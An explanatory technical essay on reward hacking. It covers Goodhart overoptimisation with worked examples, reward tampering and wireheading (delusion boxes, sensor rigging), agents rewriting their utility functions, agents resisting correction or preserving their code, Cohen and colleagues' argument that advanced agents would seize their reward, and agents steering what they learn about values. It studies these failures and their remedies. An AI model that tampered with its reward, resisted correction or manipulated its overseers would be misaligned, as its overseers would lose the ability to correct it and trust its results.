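Suppose the tidying robot has ten possible plans, each worth 5 to its owner. Its value model adds a random error to each score, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The robot picks the plan with the highest score, which here is the one with the largest error. The largest of ten such errors averages about 1.5, whereas the error of a plan picked at random averages zero. The chosen plan therefore scores about 6.5 on average but is worth only 5. With 1,000 plans the largest error averages about 3.2, and with a million about 4.9. For $n$ plans, it grows roughly as $\sqrt{2\ln n}$.

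If the plans differ in true value, part of a high score is real. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for a score $S$ that is the sum of the true value $V$ and independent normal noise $Z$. When both have mean zero,

$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid S = s] = s\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(V)}{\mathrm{Var}(V)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

Suppose a plan's score is its true value plus an independent error, both normally distributed with mean zero and equal variance. A plan that scores 3 is then worth 1.5 on average. The score overstates the plan's value, but higher-scoring plans are still better on average, so searching for longer does no harm. If more optimisation makes the true value fall, the cause must be something other than independent normal noise.

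### Rare, enormous errors

A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. When a value model's errors are heavy-tailed, an extremely high score usually comes from an extreme error on an ordinary plan. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a version of this for errors that are independent of true value and have much heavier tails than true value does. In that case, as an agent raises the minimum score it accepts, the expected true value of the plans that pass falls back towards the average of all plans. If the errors are independent and their tails are light enough, the expected true value instead keeps rising, and it rises without limit if true value is unbounded.

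The same distinction determines how well a KL penalty works. In the made-up cases below, a policy becomes slightly more likely to give a rare kind of answer whose score has a huge error.

| Tail | Error in the score | Probability under the reference policy | New probability | Gain in average score | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy | 1,000 | 10⁻⁶ | 1% | 10 | 0.08 |
| Heavy | 100,000 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.01% | 10 | 0.001 |
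| Light | 1,000 | e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ | 1% | 10 | 9.9 |
| Light | 100,000 | e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ | 0.01% | 10 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, the policy can gain 10 points at a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero by occasionally producing an answer with an enormous score. Otherwise it answers as the reference policy would, so its answers are hardly better than before. The penalty strongly discourages changing most of a policy's behaviour, but not producing these rare answers. With the light tail, the same gain always requires a KL divergence of about 10. Kwa and colleagues show that if errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, weakening the penalty makes the best policy's true value grow without limit, again provided that true value is unbounded.

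These policies are only one family among those that score well, and Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that training may not find them. They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, of 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and the scores looked mostly light-tailed. They then searched for token sequences that the larger model would overrate. A policy that used the best one they found 1% of the time would gain less than 0.03 points, despite a KL divergence of about 13. These results are reassuring about those two models, although the researchers measured the spread of scores rather than of errors. Their favourable result also requires errors to be independent of true value, which they doubt is the case in practice.

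### Low average error, high regret

Developers usually judge a reward model by its average error on held-out data. Suppose a reward model that scores rooms is exactly right, except that it overrates rooms stripped of their furniture by 100 points. If such rooms make up one in a million of the training distribution, the average error is 0.0001, and a test on 10,000 rooms has about a 1% chance of including one. But a planner that can find and produce such a room will choose it every time, so the model will overrate every room the planner chooses by 100 points.

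How much damage an average error can do depends on how far the agent's choices depart from the training data. If $D$ is the training distribution, $e(y)$ the error on outcome $y$, and $C$ the largest factor by which a policy $\pi$ raises any outcome's probability, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}|e(y)| = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim D}\!\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{D(y)}\,|e(y)|\right] \le C\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim D}|e(y)|$$

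For best-of-16 sampling from $D$, $C$ is at most 16, so the average error stays below 0.0016. An unrestricted search can raise the stripped room's probability a millionfold. The search's regret, or shortfall from the best possible result, may then be as large as the task allows, even though the reward model passed its test.

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) argues that optimising a learned reward changes the distribution on which that reward must be accurate. More data from the training distribution $D$ will lower the average error, but a low average alone doesn't rule out a disastrous mistake.

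### When a proxy can never mislead

A designer might hope for an imperfect reward, or *proxy*, that is safe however hard an agent optimises it. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, worked out when this is possible. With $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ for a policy's expected return under two reward functions, the pair is *hackable* if there are policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

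$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

If no such policies exist, the pair is *unhackable*, and improving the proxy return can never lower the true one.

The paper's example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each truly worth 1 point. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it scores a clean attic higher than a clean bedroom and kitchen. A proxy that gives 1 point each for the attic and the bedroom, and ignores the kitchen, is unhackable as long as the robot's only choice for each room is whether to clean it.

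The second proxy is no longer safe if the robot can randomise its actions. Cleaning only the attic earns 1 point under both the proxy and the true reward. Cleaning the kitchen for certain and the attic with probability 0.9 earns 0.9 under the proxy but 1.9 under the true reward, so the proxy wrongly ranks this policy below cleaning only the attic.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. Over the set of all policies, including random ones, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. Restricting the set to nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies doesn't help. Useful unhackable proxies exist for finite sets of policies, as with the robot that ignores its kitchen, but finding one requires care.

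They conclude that learned rewards are better seen as "auxiliaries to policy learning" than as specifications to optimise. Developers would therefore use a reward model to train a policy in a controlled setting, then validate the policy before deploying it. This advice suits a trained policy better than a planner, because a planner keeps using its value model to search for plans after release and can find errors in the model that no test covered.

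The definition is very strict, as Skalse and colleagues admit. A single wrongly ranked pair of policies makes a proxy hackable, even if no agent would ever encounter them. The definition also covers cases that hardly matter. For example, a dishwashing robot's proxy is hackable if the robot could have solved climate change for no proxy reward. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a looser definition, under which a proxy that correlates with the true reward is hackable only if optimising it fully leads to a lower true reward than some base policy earns.

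### Why the true reward turns down

Karwowski and colleagues explain geometrically how optimising a proxy can help at first and do harm later. Suppose a robot has up to one hour to divide between shelving books and washing dishes. The proxy gives 2 points per hour for books and 1 for dishes, but the owner's true values are the reverse.

Training starts with an idle robot and increases the time on each job in proportion to its proxy points. Both rewards rise until the robot spends 40 minutes on books and 20 on dishes, which earns 1.67 proxy points and 1.33 true points. The hour is now full, so the robot can raise its proxy score only by moving time from dishes to books. When it spends the whole hour on books, the proxy reward reaches 2 but the true reward has fallen to 1. Real environments limit a policy in many such ways. Each time training reaches a limit, it changes direction, and the new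 direction may lower the true reward.

The researchers tested how common this is in small simulated environments, including grids, trees and random networks of states. They made proxies by blending the true reward with another random one. In 19.3% of experiments, the true reward rose and then fell as they optimised the proxy harder.

Their remedy is to stop training early. The designer supplies an upper limit $\theta$ on the angle between the two rewards, treated as vectors. The angle between (2, 1) and (1, 2) is about 37°. Training stops when the proxy's gain per unit of change in behaviour drops below $\sin\theta$ times the length of the proxy vector, which here is 0.6 × 2.24 = 1.34. The robot's proxy reward rises by 2.24 per unit while its hour is filling up and by only 0.71 afterwards, so training stops at the 40–20 split.

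The rule prevented the fall in every experiment. But it stops optimisation as soon as any candidate for the true reward within the angle $\theta$ could decline, even if the actual one would have kept rising. On average, stopping early lost between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the size and type of environment. If the designer sets $\theta$ too low, the guarantee no longer holds.

### The curves of 2022

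Gao and colleagues made the first systematic measurements of this effect in language models. Human judgements were too expensive to collect at every stage, so they used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model instead. They had it label 100,000 comparisons, then trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels, ranging from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model's answers against a proxy and tracked how the gold model scored them.

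They measured the distance from the initial policy as $d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$. Setting the initial gold score at zero, they found that these curves fitted best-of-$n$ sampling and reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

Each method has its own values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$. In both curves, $\alpha$ determines the early gain and $\beta$ the later loss. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. The researchers chose the best-of-$n$ formula from data up to $n$ = 1,000, where the KL divergence is about 6. It then correctly predicted results up to $n$ = 60,000, where the KL divergence is about 10.

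With reinforcement learning, the gold score rose and later fell at much larger KL divergences from the initial policy than with best-of-$n$. Best-of-$n$ searches close to the initial policy, and its KL grows with the logarithm of $n$. Each step of reinforcement learning starts from the policy the previous step produced, and the KL grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. The same KL limit therefore allows different amounts of optimisation under the two methods. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold scores against proxy scores instead, the methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score.

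Adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning made the policy settle sooner, much like early stopping, but didn't raise the gold score reached at any given distance. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

If the proxy's only errors had been normally distributed noise, the gold score would have kept rising. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold score mainly to answers unlike those the proxy had trained on. For instance, longer answers might always be better in the training data, so the proxy learns to reward length even past the point where it stops helping. Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, and more data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons every proxy did little better than chance. These results all concern the gap between the proxy and the gold model, and leave out any difference between the gold model and what people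 want.

### What later work has measured

Methods that train no separate reward model, such as direct preference optimisation, also overoptimise. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgement of the answers as the gold standard and found that the 2022 curve for reinforcement learning fitted these methods well. Correcting for answer length did not solve the problem and may have made it worse.

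The 2022 experiments had no clear rule for how the gain depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one. They treat answers as having independent, normally distributed true values with standard deviation $\sigma$. If a reward model learns from $M$ comparisons and the policy may move a KL distance of at most $K$, the gain in true value is at most

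$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question. Beyond a certain point, a larger $K$ brings no further gain and risks overoptimisation unless $M$ grows too. To keep pace, $K$ should grow with the logarithm of $M$, so each further step in optimisation needs many times more data.

Aouad and colleagues checked the data part of the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, choosing the best $n$, up to 8,192, for each proxy. Increasing the number of comparisons, $M$, from 600 to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\ln M}$ only from 2.5 to 3.6, and the best gold score closely followed this slow growth. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, $\sqrt{\ln M}$ accounted for 99.2% of the variation in that score, compared with 57% for $M$ itself. Plain $\ln M$ accounted for 99.0%,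 so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the exact formula. They selected or reweighted existing answers and did not train a policy, and they have not yet tested the rule on human preferences.

It is unclear whether more capable policies overoptimise more. Gao and colleagues found similar amounts of overoptimisation in policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, but *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that they compared only those two sizes. The same review cites evidence that more capable agents often exploit misspecified rewards, and other evidence that a 6.9-billion-parameter model overoptimises less than a 1-billion one under direct methods. The second result is hard to apply to ordinary reward models, because direct methods use a single network for both the policy and the implied scores, so a larger policy also means a larger value model.

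The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that evaluators with stronger reasoning are not necessarily harder to exploit, and that retraining the reward model on fresh feedback brings diminishing gains. Gao and colleagues had predicted these diminishing gains. Under simplifying assumptions, splitting the same total distance $d$ into $k$ rounds of retraining adds $\beta d \ln k$ to the final gold score, so going from one round to two helps as much as going from four to eight.

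### Asking several reward models

Another approach is to train several reward models and distrust any answer they disagree on. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compared three ways of combining an ensemble's scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a penalty $\lambda$ times the variance. The table applies all three to made-up scores for two rooms, with $\lambda = 0.5$.

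| Room | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy | 3.0, 3.2, 2.8, 3.1, 2.9 | 3.0 | **2.8** | **2.99** |
| Stripped bare | 9, 2, 1, 8, 0 | **4.0** | 0 | −3.0 |

The mean rule still selects the stripped room because two models score it far too high. The other two rules are pessimistic, and both select the tidy room.

Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on the same data from different random seeds, using a larger model as the gold standard. In some runs they mislabelled 25% of the comparisons, because real annotators often disagree. In best-of-$n$ sampling with up to 12,500 answers, neither pessimistic rule led to overoptimisation, but averaging the models' scores did when the labels were noisy. Ensembles achieved final gold scores up to about 30% higher than single models with clean labels, and up to about 75% higher with noisy ones.

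Under reinforcement learning, the pessimistic rules reduced overoptimisation but needed a small KL penalty, weighted at 0.01, to prevent it. A single reward model trained on noisy labels needed a weight of 0.2, which substantially reduced performance. So the ensemble let the policy move further from its starting point before the scores became misleading.

Disagreement between the models reveals only the errors they don't share. These five started from the same pretrained network and were trained on the same comparisons, so if the data made longer answers look better, all five could overrate length and the variance would stay low. Ensembles also take more memory and computing power than a single model. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) therefore proposes an estimate of uncertainty that needs less of both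 and that developers can add to one existing reward model.

### Optimising less

Designers can also limit the search without changing the value model. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) identifies conditions under which optimising an imperfect proxy too hard must lower true performance, and introduces HedgeTune, a method for choosing how hard to optimise. In its experiments, using HedgeTune clearly outperformed standard best-of-$n$ sampling with little extra computation.

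*Quantilisation* is an older proposal by Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2015), gives the example of an agent that maximises its stock market winnings regardless of whether it causes a crash. A *quantiliser* starts from a base distribution of actions that people trust, such as what a human trader might do. It ranks these actions by expected utility and chooses one at random from the top fraction $q$.

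No action then becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was under the base distribution. If one trusted action in a million would crash the market, an agent that picks from the top 1% has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of choosing one. A maximiser with the same utility function might choose one every time.

The guarantee is only as good as the base distribution. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilisation to taking a random apple from a large heap that contains one rotten one, and asks where a trusted distribution would come from. *when to use quantilization* adds that the method assumes any failures missing from the utility function are ones the designers rarely commit themselves. If the base distribution contains many bad actions that the utility function overrates, the top 1% of actions may consist largely of them.

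A smaller $q$ normally gives better results but a weaker guarantee. If errors are heavy-tailed, the result of Kwa and colleagues implies that lowering $q$ will eventually add risk without adding value. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, predicts that quantilisers will sacrifice too much performance to be worthwhile, because they restrict the agent's planning on every task, including those where its value model is right. It describes as more promising the training of agents to look only a short way ahead, using an overseer's approval in place of later consequences, since this removes the incentive for elaborate plans to exploit the reward. Karwowski and colleagues likewise found a smaller fall in true reward when they trained short-sighted agents.

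## Whether the utility is computed on the world or on the agent's inputs

An agent can also get a high score without improving anything. The tidying robot could tape a photograph of a tidy room over its camera. This is called *wireheading*, after a 1954 experiment in which rats pressed a bar to send a current into the reward centre of their own brains, and neglected to eat. Wireheading is a form of *tampering*, which means changing the sensors, code or stored function that produce a score, instead of changing the outcome. Whether a planner has a reason to tamper depends largely on what its utility function takes as input.

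Suppose a reward model on a separate computer scores the camera image and sends the robot a number. Three robots have the same world model and predict the same results for three plans, but each maximises a different column of this table.

| Plan | Number the robot receives | Its utility for the image | Its utility for the room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy the room | 8 | 8 | **8** |
| Tape a photograph over the lens | **10** | **10** | 2 |
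| Reprogram the receiver to report 10 | **10** | 2 | 2 |

All three robots correctly predict what their actions would do, but only the one that applies a utility function to the predicted state of the room tidies it. The robot that applies a utility function to its observations tapes up the photograph, and the robot that maximises the number has two equally good ways to cheat.

### The delusion box

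Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, generalised the taped photograph to a *delusion box*, a device that sits between the world and the agent's senses. The agent can program it to replace any observation with any other. They asked what four idealised agents, modelled on AIXI, would do with it.

A reinforcement learning agent programs the box to give it the maximum reward of 1 at every step. Let $p$ be the probability it assigns to the box's existence and $\bar r$ its average reward without the box. Using the box is worth at least $p$ per step, and not using it is worth at most $p\bar r + (1-p)$. The agent therefore uses the box at the latest when

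$$p > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

An agent that earns 0.8 honestly needs to be about 83% sure that the box exists, and one that earns 0.5 needs to be 67% sure. Either agent can become that sure by exploring.

The second agent has a goal defined on its observations, and the goal's value halves with each step of delay. If faking the right observation takes one step and reaching the goal takes 20, the argument implies that this agent will use the box even if it thinks there is only about a 1 in 500,000 chance that the box exists. An agent that gets utility for predicting its next observation uses the box to make its observations monotonous. Only an agent that seeks knowledge doesn't use the box constantly, because the output of a program it wrote itself teaches it little about the world.

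Ring and Orseau then let the environment rewrite the agent's code. A reinforcement learning agent that already gets the maximum reward at every step can lose reward only if something changes its code. In the simplified case they analysed, its best policy was the same as that of an agent that seeks only to preserve its own code. Such an agent could be hard to switch off. It can also still observe the world accurately, because it has to fake only its reward. The goal-seeking agent has to fake its observations, so it may miss threats. Ring and Orseau argue for most of these results without fully proving them.

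### Scoring an inferred world

None of those four agents applied its utility function to the state of the world. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposed an agent that does so in two steps. It infers the most probable model $q$ of its environment from its whole history $h$ of actions and observations. It then averages its utility over the hidden states $z$ that the model considers possible:

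$$u(h) = \sum_z P(z \mid h, q)\; u_q(h, z)$$

Suppose a tidy room is worth 8 to the robot and an untidy one 2. If the robot tidies, it will be 95% sure that the room is tidy, so the plan is worth 0.95 × 8 + 0.05 × 2 = 7.7. If it tapes up the photograph, the image will look perfect, but the history will include the taping, so the robot will be only 5% sure that the room is tidy and the plan is worth 2.3. The history has to include actions because the image alone would look the same in both cases. Hibbard compares this to his concern for his dogs. He can't see them, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen, and he would not be satisfied by anything that stopped him from knowing how they were.

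The designers have to write this utility function before the agent has learned the model it refers to. Hibbard suggests giving the agent specifications, such as a person's name, address and photograph, which it matches to structures in its model as it learns. If nothing matches, the agent fails or keeps searching. He supports the proposal with two worked examples, not a general proof, and doesn't expect it to work in every possible environment. More fundamentally, *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* notes that when reward depends on hidden states, the learning problem is in general unsolvable, even if the agent can't make irreversible mistakes. If dust behind the sofa never affects anything a robot can observe, experience can't teach the robot which actions remove the dust.

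A related approach gives the agent's beliefs, instead of its raw observations, to a separate reward function. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a small grid where an agent should push diamonds into a goal area but can also stick pictures of diamonds on its camera. The agent's first observations are accurate and it can remove the pictures later, so training a model to predict its observations encourages the model to keep track of the real diamonds. The method works only if the reward function interprets the agent's beliefs correctly. Otherwise the agent can look for beliefs that the reward function misinterprets.

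### Treating reward as evidence

Few designers could write down a utility function over world states, whereas almost anyone can reward a machine for doing well. Everitt and Hutter tried to keep this convenience without the wireheading. In their *value reinforcement learning*, the agent tries to maximise an unknown true utility function, and it treats the reward as evidence about what that function is. A person looks at the state $s$ and issues a reward equal to its true utility, but tampering may change the number before the agent receives it as $r$. The agent starts with probabilities $C(u)$ for different utility functions and updates them on the reward. An action is worth

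$$V(a) = \sum_s B(s \mid a) \sum_r B(r \mid s) \sum_u u(s)\,C(u \mid s,r)$$

where $B$ is the world model, which predicts both the state and the reward that will arrive.

This agent has as much reason to tamper as an ordinary reinforcement learner. After receiving reward $r$ in state $s$, it keeps only the utility functions that give $s$ the value $r$. The expected utility of the state is then $r$, whatever the state is, and $V(a)$ reduces to expected reward.

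Everitt and Hutter work through a chess example in which the agent considers two utility functions and can either reach a neutral position or lose.

| Utility function | Probability | Neutral position | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losing is bad (the true one) | 2/3 | 0 | −1 |
| Losing is good | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |

If the agent loses and also sets its sensor to report 1, the evidence will show with certainty that losing is good. This plan is worth 1 and the neutral position is worth 0, so the agent loses on purpose.

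Their remedy is to allow only *consistency-preserving* actions. For every state $s$ that an action might lead to, and every reward $r$, the action must satisfy

$$B(r \mid s) = C(r \mid s)$$

The left side is the world model's probability that reward $r$ will arrive. The right side is the probability that $r$ is the state's true utility, according to the agent's beliefs about values. After a loss, the probability under those beliefs is 2/3 for a reward of −1 and 1/3 for a reward of 1. With the rigged sensor, the world model predicts a reward of 1 with certainty. The two sides differ, so the agent may not rig the sensor. Nobody had to list the ways of rigging a sensor or find the part of the agent's memory that represents one.

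For the actions that remain, the probability that the agent expects to give a utility function after seeing the reward is

$$\mathbb{E}_r\big[C(u \mid s,r)\big] = C(u)\sum_r \frac{B(r \mid s)}{C(r \mid s)}\,C(r \mid s,u) = C(u)$$

because the fraction is always 1 and the remaining probabilities add up to 1. So the agent can't expect an action to shift its beliefs about values in any particular direction, though the reward that actually arrives can still change them. Everitt and Hutter compare this to looking in a fridge. Deciding to look is no evidence that there is milk inside, but seeing the milk is. An honest loss is now worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, which is less than 0, so the agent avoids losing. They also tested the idea in a toy world with 20 states. The ordinary reinforcement learner always chose a state where its sensor falsely reported the maximum reward. The restricted agent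 learned its probabilities over ten candidate utility functions accurately, and under most settings its allowed actions included no tampering at all.

The restriction requires $B$ and $C$ to agree wherever nobody has tampered, and designers have to arrange this. One way is to find states that are certainly free of tampering and calculate $C$ from the rewards that $B$ predicts there. Two well-chosen states were enough in the toy world, but that world had only ten utility functions and seven levels of reward. If the world model became better than the value beliefs at predicting a person's honest reactions, the restriction would rule out honest actions as well. Everitt and Hutter leave open whether approximate agreement would be enough, and they prove their result only for an agent that takes one action and receives one reward. An agent that takes many actions can also influence what it learns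 about values without corrupting a sensor.

### Which utility function judges the future

An agent can also tamper with its utility function. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, imagine a chess program that finds a bug in its text interface. By typing a certain command instead of a move, it can replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. Whether it has a reason to do this depends on whether it evaluates the future after the change with its current utility function or the new one, and on whether it foresees how the change would affect its behaviour.

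Suppose the tidying robot could replace its utility function with one that gives every room a 10. It would then have no reason to tidy, and the room would be worth 2 by its present function. If it kept its present function, it would tidy, and the room would be worth 8 by that function.

| Type of agent | Function it uses to judge the future | Behaviour it expects after the change | Value of leaving the function alone | Value of replacing it |
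|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | whichever it will have then | makes no difference | 8 | **10** |
| Ignorant | the present one | goes on tidying | 8 | 8 |
| Realistic | the present one | stops tidying | **8** | 2 |

The hedonistic agent rewrites its utility function. The ignorant agent is indifferent, so it might rewrite the function or damage itself by accident. The realistic agent refuses. Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, any changes it makes to itself will leave its actions just as good by its original utility function, so its designers do not need to add a penalty for self-modification. The theorem does not cover the function's inputs, so a realistic chess program might still alter the program that runs the chessboard.

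The calculation that stops a realistic agent from corrupting its utility function also gives it a reason to resist corrections. For example, the robot that gave a broken jigsaw a weight of 5 preferred to move the jigsaw, a plan worth 6.5. Its owner wants to raise the weight to 10, which would make the robot work around the jigsaw instead. That plan is worth only 6.25 by the robot's present function. The robot would therefore lose 0.25 by accepting the correction, so it has a reason to prevent the correction if it would lose less by doing so. For the same reason, a realistic agent would rather turn its learning off if learning about values means changing its utility function.

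In their 2019 paper, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues show how to avoid this resistance. They put an agent in a grid with rocks and diamonds. The user wants diamonds, but the agent's reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. The user corrects the function if the agent walks past, and the agent can change the function itself by stepping on certain tiles. An ordinary reinforcement learner would change the function to reward both rocks and diamonds, then collect both. An agent that judges the future by its current function and foresees how a change would affect its behaviour would avoid the user and collect rocks. But an agent that plans each step as though its current function will govern all its later actions gains nothing by altering or protecting the function. It would not avoid the user, so it would receive the correction and collect diamonds.

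This last agent plans in the same way as the ignorant agent of 2016. It ignores future changes to its function, so people can correct it, but it also doesn't try to protect the function from accidents. Designers therefore have to decide whether allowing correction or preventing accidental changes matters more. The result also assumes that the function affects the world only through the agent's own actions. If people or other machines can read the function, the agent may have a reason to change it to look cooperative.

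### The argument that advanced agents will seize their reward

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that an advanced agent that has to learn its goal from what it observes is likely to tamper with its reward by default. Suppose people send a large reward when they are satisfied with the world. The agent may conclude that the sending of the reward satisfied them, and no observation can refute this.

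As far as the robot can tell, its goal could be either a tidy room or a high number from the receiver, because both hypotheses have fitted every reward so far equally well. The robot could test them by spending a day with the receiver reprogrammed to report 10. If the goal is the number, it gets 10 points that day and every day afterwards instead of the 8 it gets for tidying, a gain of 2 per day. If the goal is tidiness, it loses 6 points once and goes back to work. Even if the robot gives the number hypothesis a probability of only 0.1, the test is worthwhile over any period longer than 27 days, the point at which the expected gain equals the expected loss (0.1 × 2 × 27 = 0.9 × 6).

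An agent that reached this conclusion would have a reason to protect its reward from anyone who might interfere. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* summarises the prediction that a sufficiently advanced agent would outcompete people for resources such as energy, leaving none for growing food.

Several of the argument's assumptions are disputable. One is that the agent plans to achieve whatever it thinks its reward indicates. Turner denies that training with reward usually produces such an agent, and if he is right, the argument doesn't apply to most trained policies. Another is that the agent has no strong initial bias towards the intended hypothesis. A system that already has the concept of a tidy room from human text might have such a bias, though it would also have the concept of reward. An agent that treats reward as fallible evidence, as Everitt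 and Hutter propose, could attribute a 10 in a messy room to the broken receiver, and would then learn nothing about its goal from the test. This protection has to come from the agent's prior beliefs, because the observations fit both explanations.

The agent must also be able to seize its reward and defeat the people who try to stop it. A program that can only output chess moves to a secure board may have no way to do this, but an agent with internet access has far more options. Cohen and colleagues discuss several ways of avoiding the problem, including short-sighted agents, imitation of people, quantilisation and inverse reinforcement learning, and have concerns about each.

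Experiments with language models test this argument only indirectly, because most of them study trained policies rather than planners that maximise predicted reward. In older experiments, such as the Anthropic one that Turner cites, some models tampered, but rarely. Training can make tampering much more common, as it did in Redwood's two coding models, but a model can learn to edit test files without reasoning as Cohen's agent does.

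Developers who prevented tampering would still have to choose the right objective. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue that a sufficiently capable agent pursuing a fixed objective about outcomes will tend to cause a catastrophe, because human preferences are too complex to write down correctly. They accept that most known cases of reward hacking are harmless and that developers can usually fix them by changing the objective.

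### When the world model changes

A utility function defined on world states must refer to the variables of a world model, and learning may replace those variables. de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an *ontological crisis*, where an ontology is the set of things that a model treats as existing. In his example, an agent that knows classical physics aims to keep a region at a certain temperature, which its designers defined by the movement of atoms. The agent then learns quantum physics, where atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear in the model. The new model predicts better, but the old utility function no longer applies to it.

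He proposes translating each state of the new model into a probability distribution over states of the old one, then applying the old utility function. A program searches for a pair of translations, one in each direction, that let each model reproduce the other's predictions as closely as possible, as measured by KL divergence.

de Blanc tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions and has the goal of standing at the right-hand end. The agent then discovers that there are five positions. The best translation from ten runs of the search matched the two ends to the two ends. It also matched the new second position to the old second and the new fourth to the old third, and split the new middle position almost equally between the old second and third. The right-hand end therefore keeps its utility of 1 and the other positions get 0, as most people would expect.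 With a different goal the answer is less clear. If the agent had wanted to stand in the old second position, the same translation would give the new second position a utility of 1 and the middle one about 0.5, and nothing in the agent's original goal settles whether that is right. de Blanc describes the method as ad hoc, and it requires too much computation for large models.

Designers can avoid the crisis by defining utility on the agent's observations, which have the same format whatever the agent believes about the world. AIXI's utility is defined this way, which gives it a reason to use the delusion box. De Blanc rejects defining utility on observations because designers care about changes in the world, and a reward signal is only a proxy for those changes.

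Retraining can cause the same problem without any revolution in physics. In an example from Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, a world model that is 90% confident of one state over another stores this belief as (0.9, 0.1). After retraining, it might store the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function that treats the first number as the probability of a tidy room would then favour a messy one, although nothing in the room has changed. An agent that foresees this has a reason to stop its world model from changing, or to alter the reward function to match. An agent that ignores future changes has no such reason, so its engineers would have to update the reward function whenever retraining changed how the model stores its beliefs.

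## When an agent can steer what it learns about values

Unlike the single-action agent in Everitt and Hutter's proof, the tidying robot takes many actions and keeps learning about its owner between them. That makes it an *online value learner*, an agent that acts on its value model while still learning it. Suppose it doesn't know whether the owner wants the desk cleared or the papers left out, and clearing the desk is easier. It could ask "Shall I clear the desk?" while the owner is on the phone and likely to nod at anything. The nod would be real, and the robot would not have touched a sensor or any code, but it would have determined the answer by choosing when to ask.

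*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) presents a theory of when an agent can steer what it learns about values and when it gains by doing so.

### Learning as a rule from histories to rewards

In their theory, an agent takes $n$ actions and makes an observation after each one. Together these form a complete history, $h_n = a_1o_1 \dots a_no_n$. A reward function $R$ gives every complete history a number. A *learning process* $\rho$ is any rule that gives probabilities to reward functions once the history is complete:

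$$P(R \mid h_n, \rho)$$

This definition covers many processes that nobody would ordinarily call learning. For example, in *Learning and manipulating learning*, an introduction to the paper, Armstrong imagines an AI that has to find out whether people prefer cake or death. The AI works out which of the two would be easier for it to supply, writes that word on the ground, and then takes what is written there as the answer.

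The agent picks the policy $\pi$ with the highest value

$$V(\pi) = \sum_{h_n} P(h_n \mid \pi, \xi) \sum_R P(R \mid h_n, \rho)\, R(h_n)$$

where $\xi$ is its prior, the probabilities it gives at the start to different environments $\mu$. The history has two roles in this formula. It is what the reward function scores, and it also determines which reward function does the scoring. An agent can therefore raise $V$ by doing better, or by ending up with a reward function that is easier to satisfy.

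A process is *unriggable* if the agent can't expect to push the result in any direction. Let $e_\rho(h_n) = \sum_R P(R \mid h_n,\rho)\,R$ be the average of the reward functions that the process considers possible after a history. The process is unriggable if, from every partial history $h_m$, the sum

$$\sum_{h_n} P(h_n \mid h_m, \pi, \xi)\; e_\rho(h_n)$$

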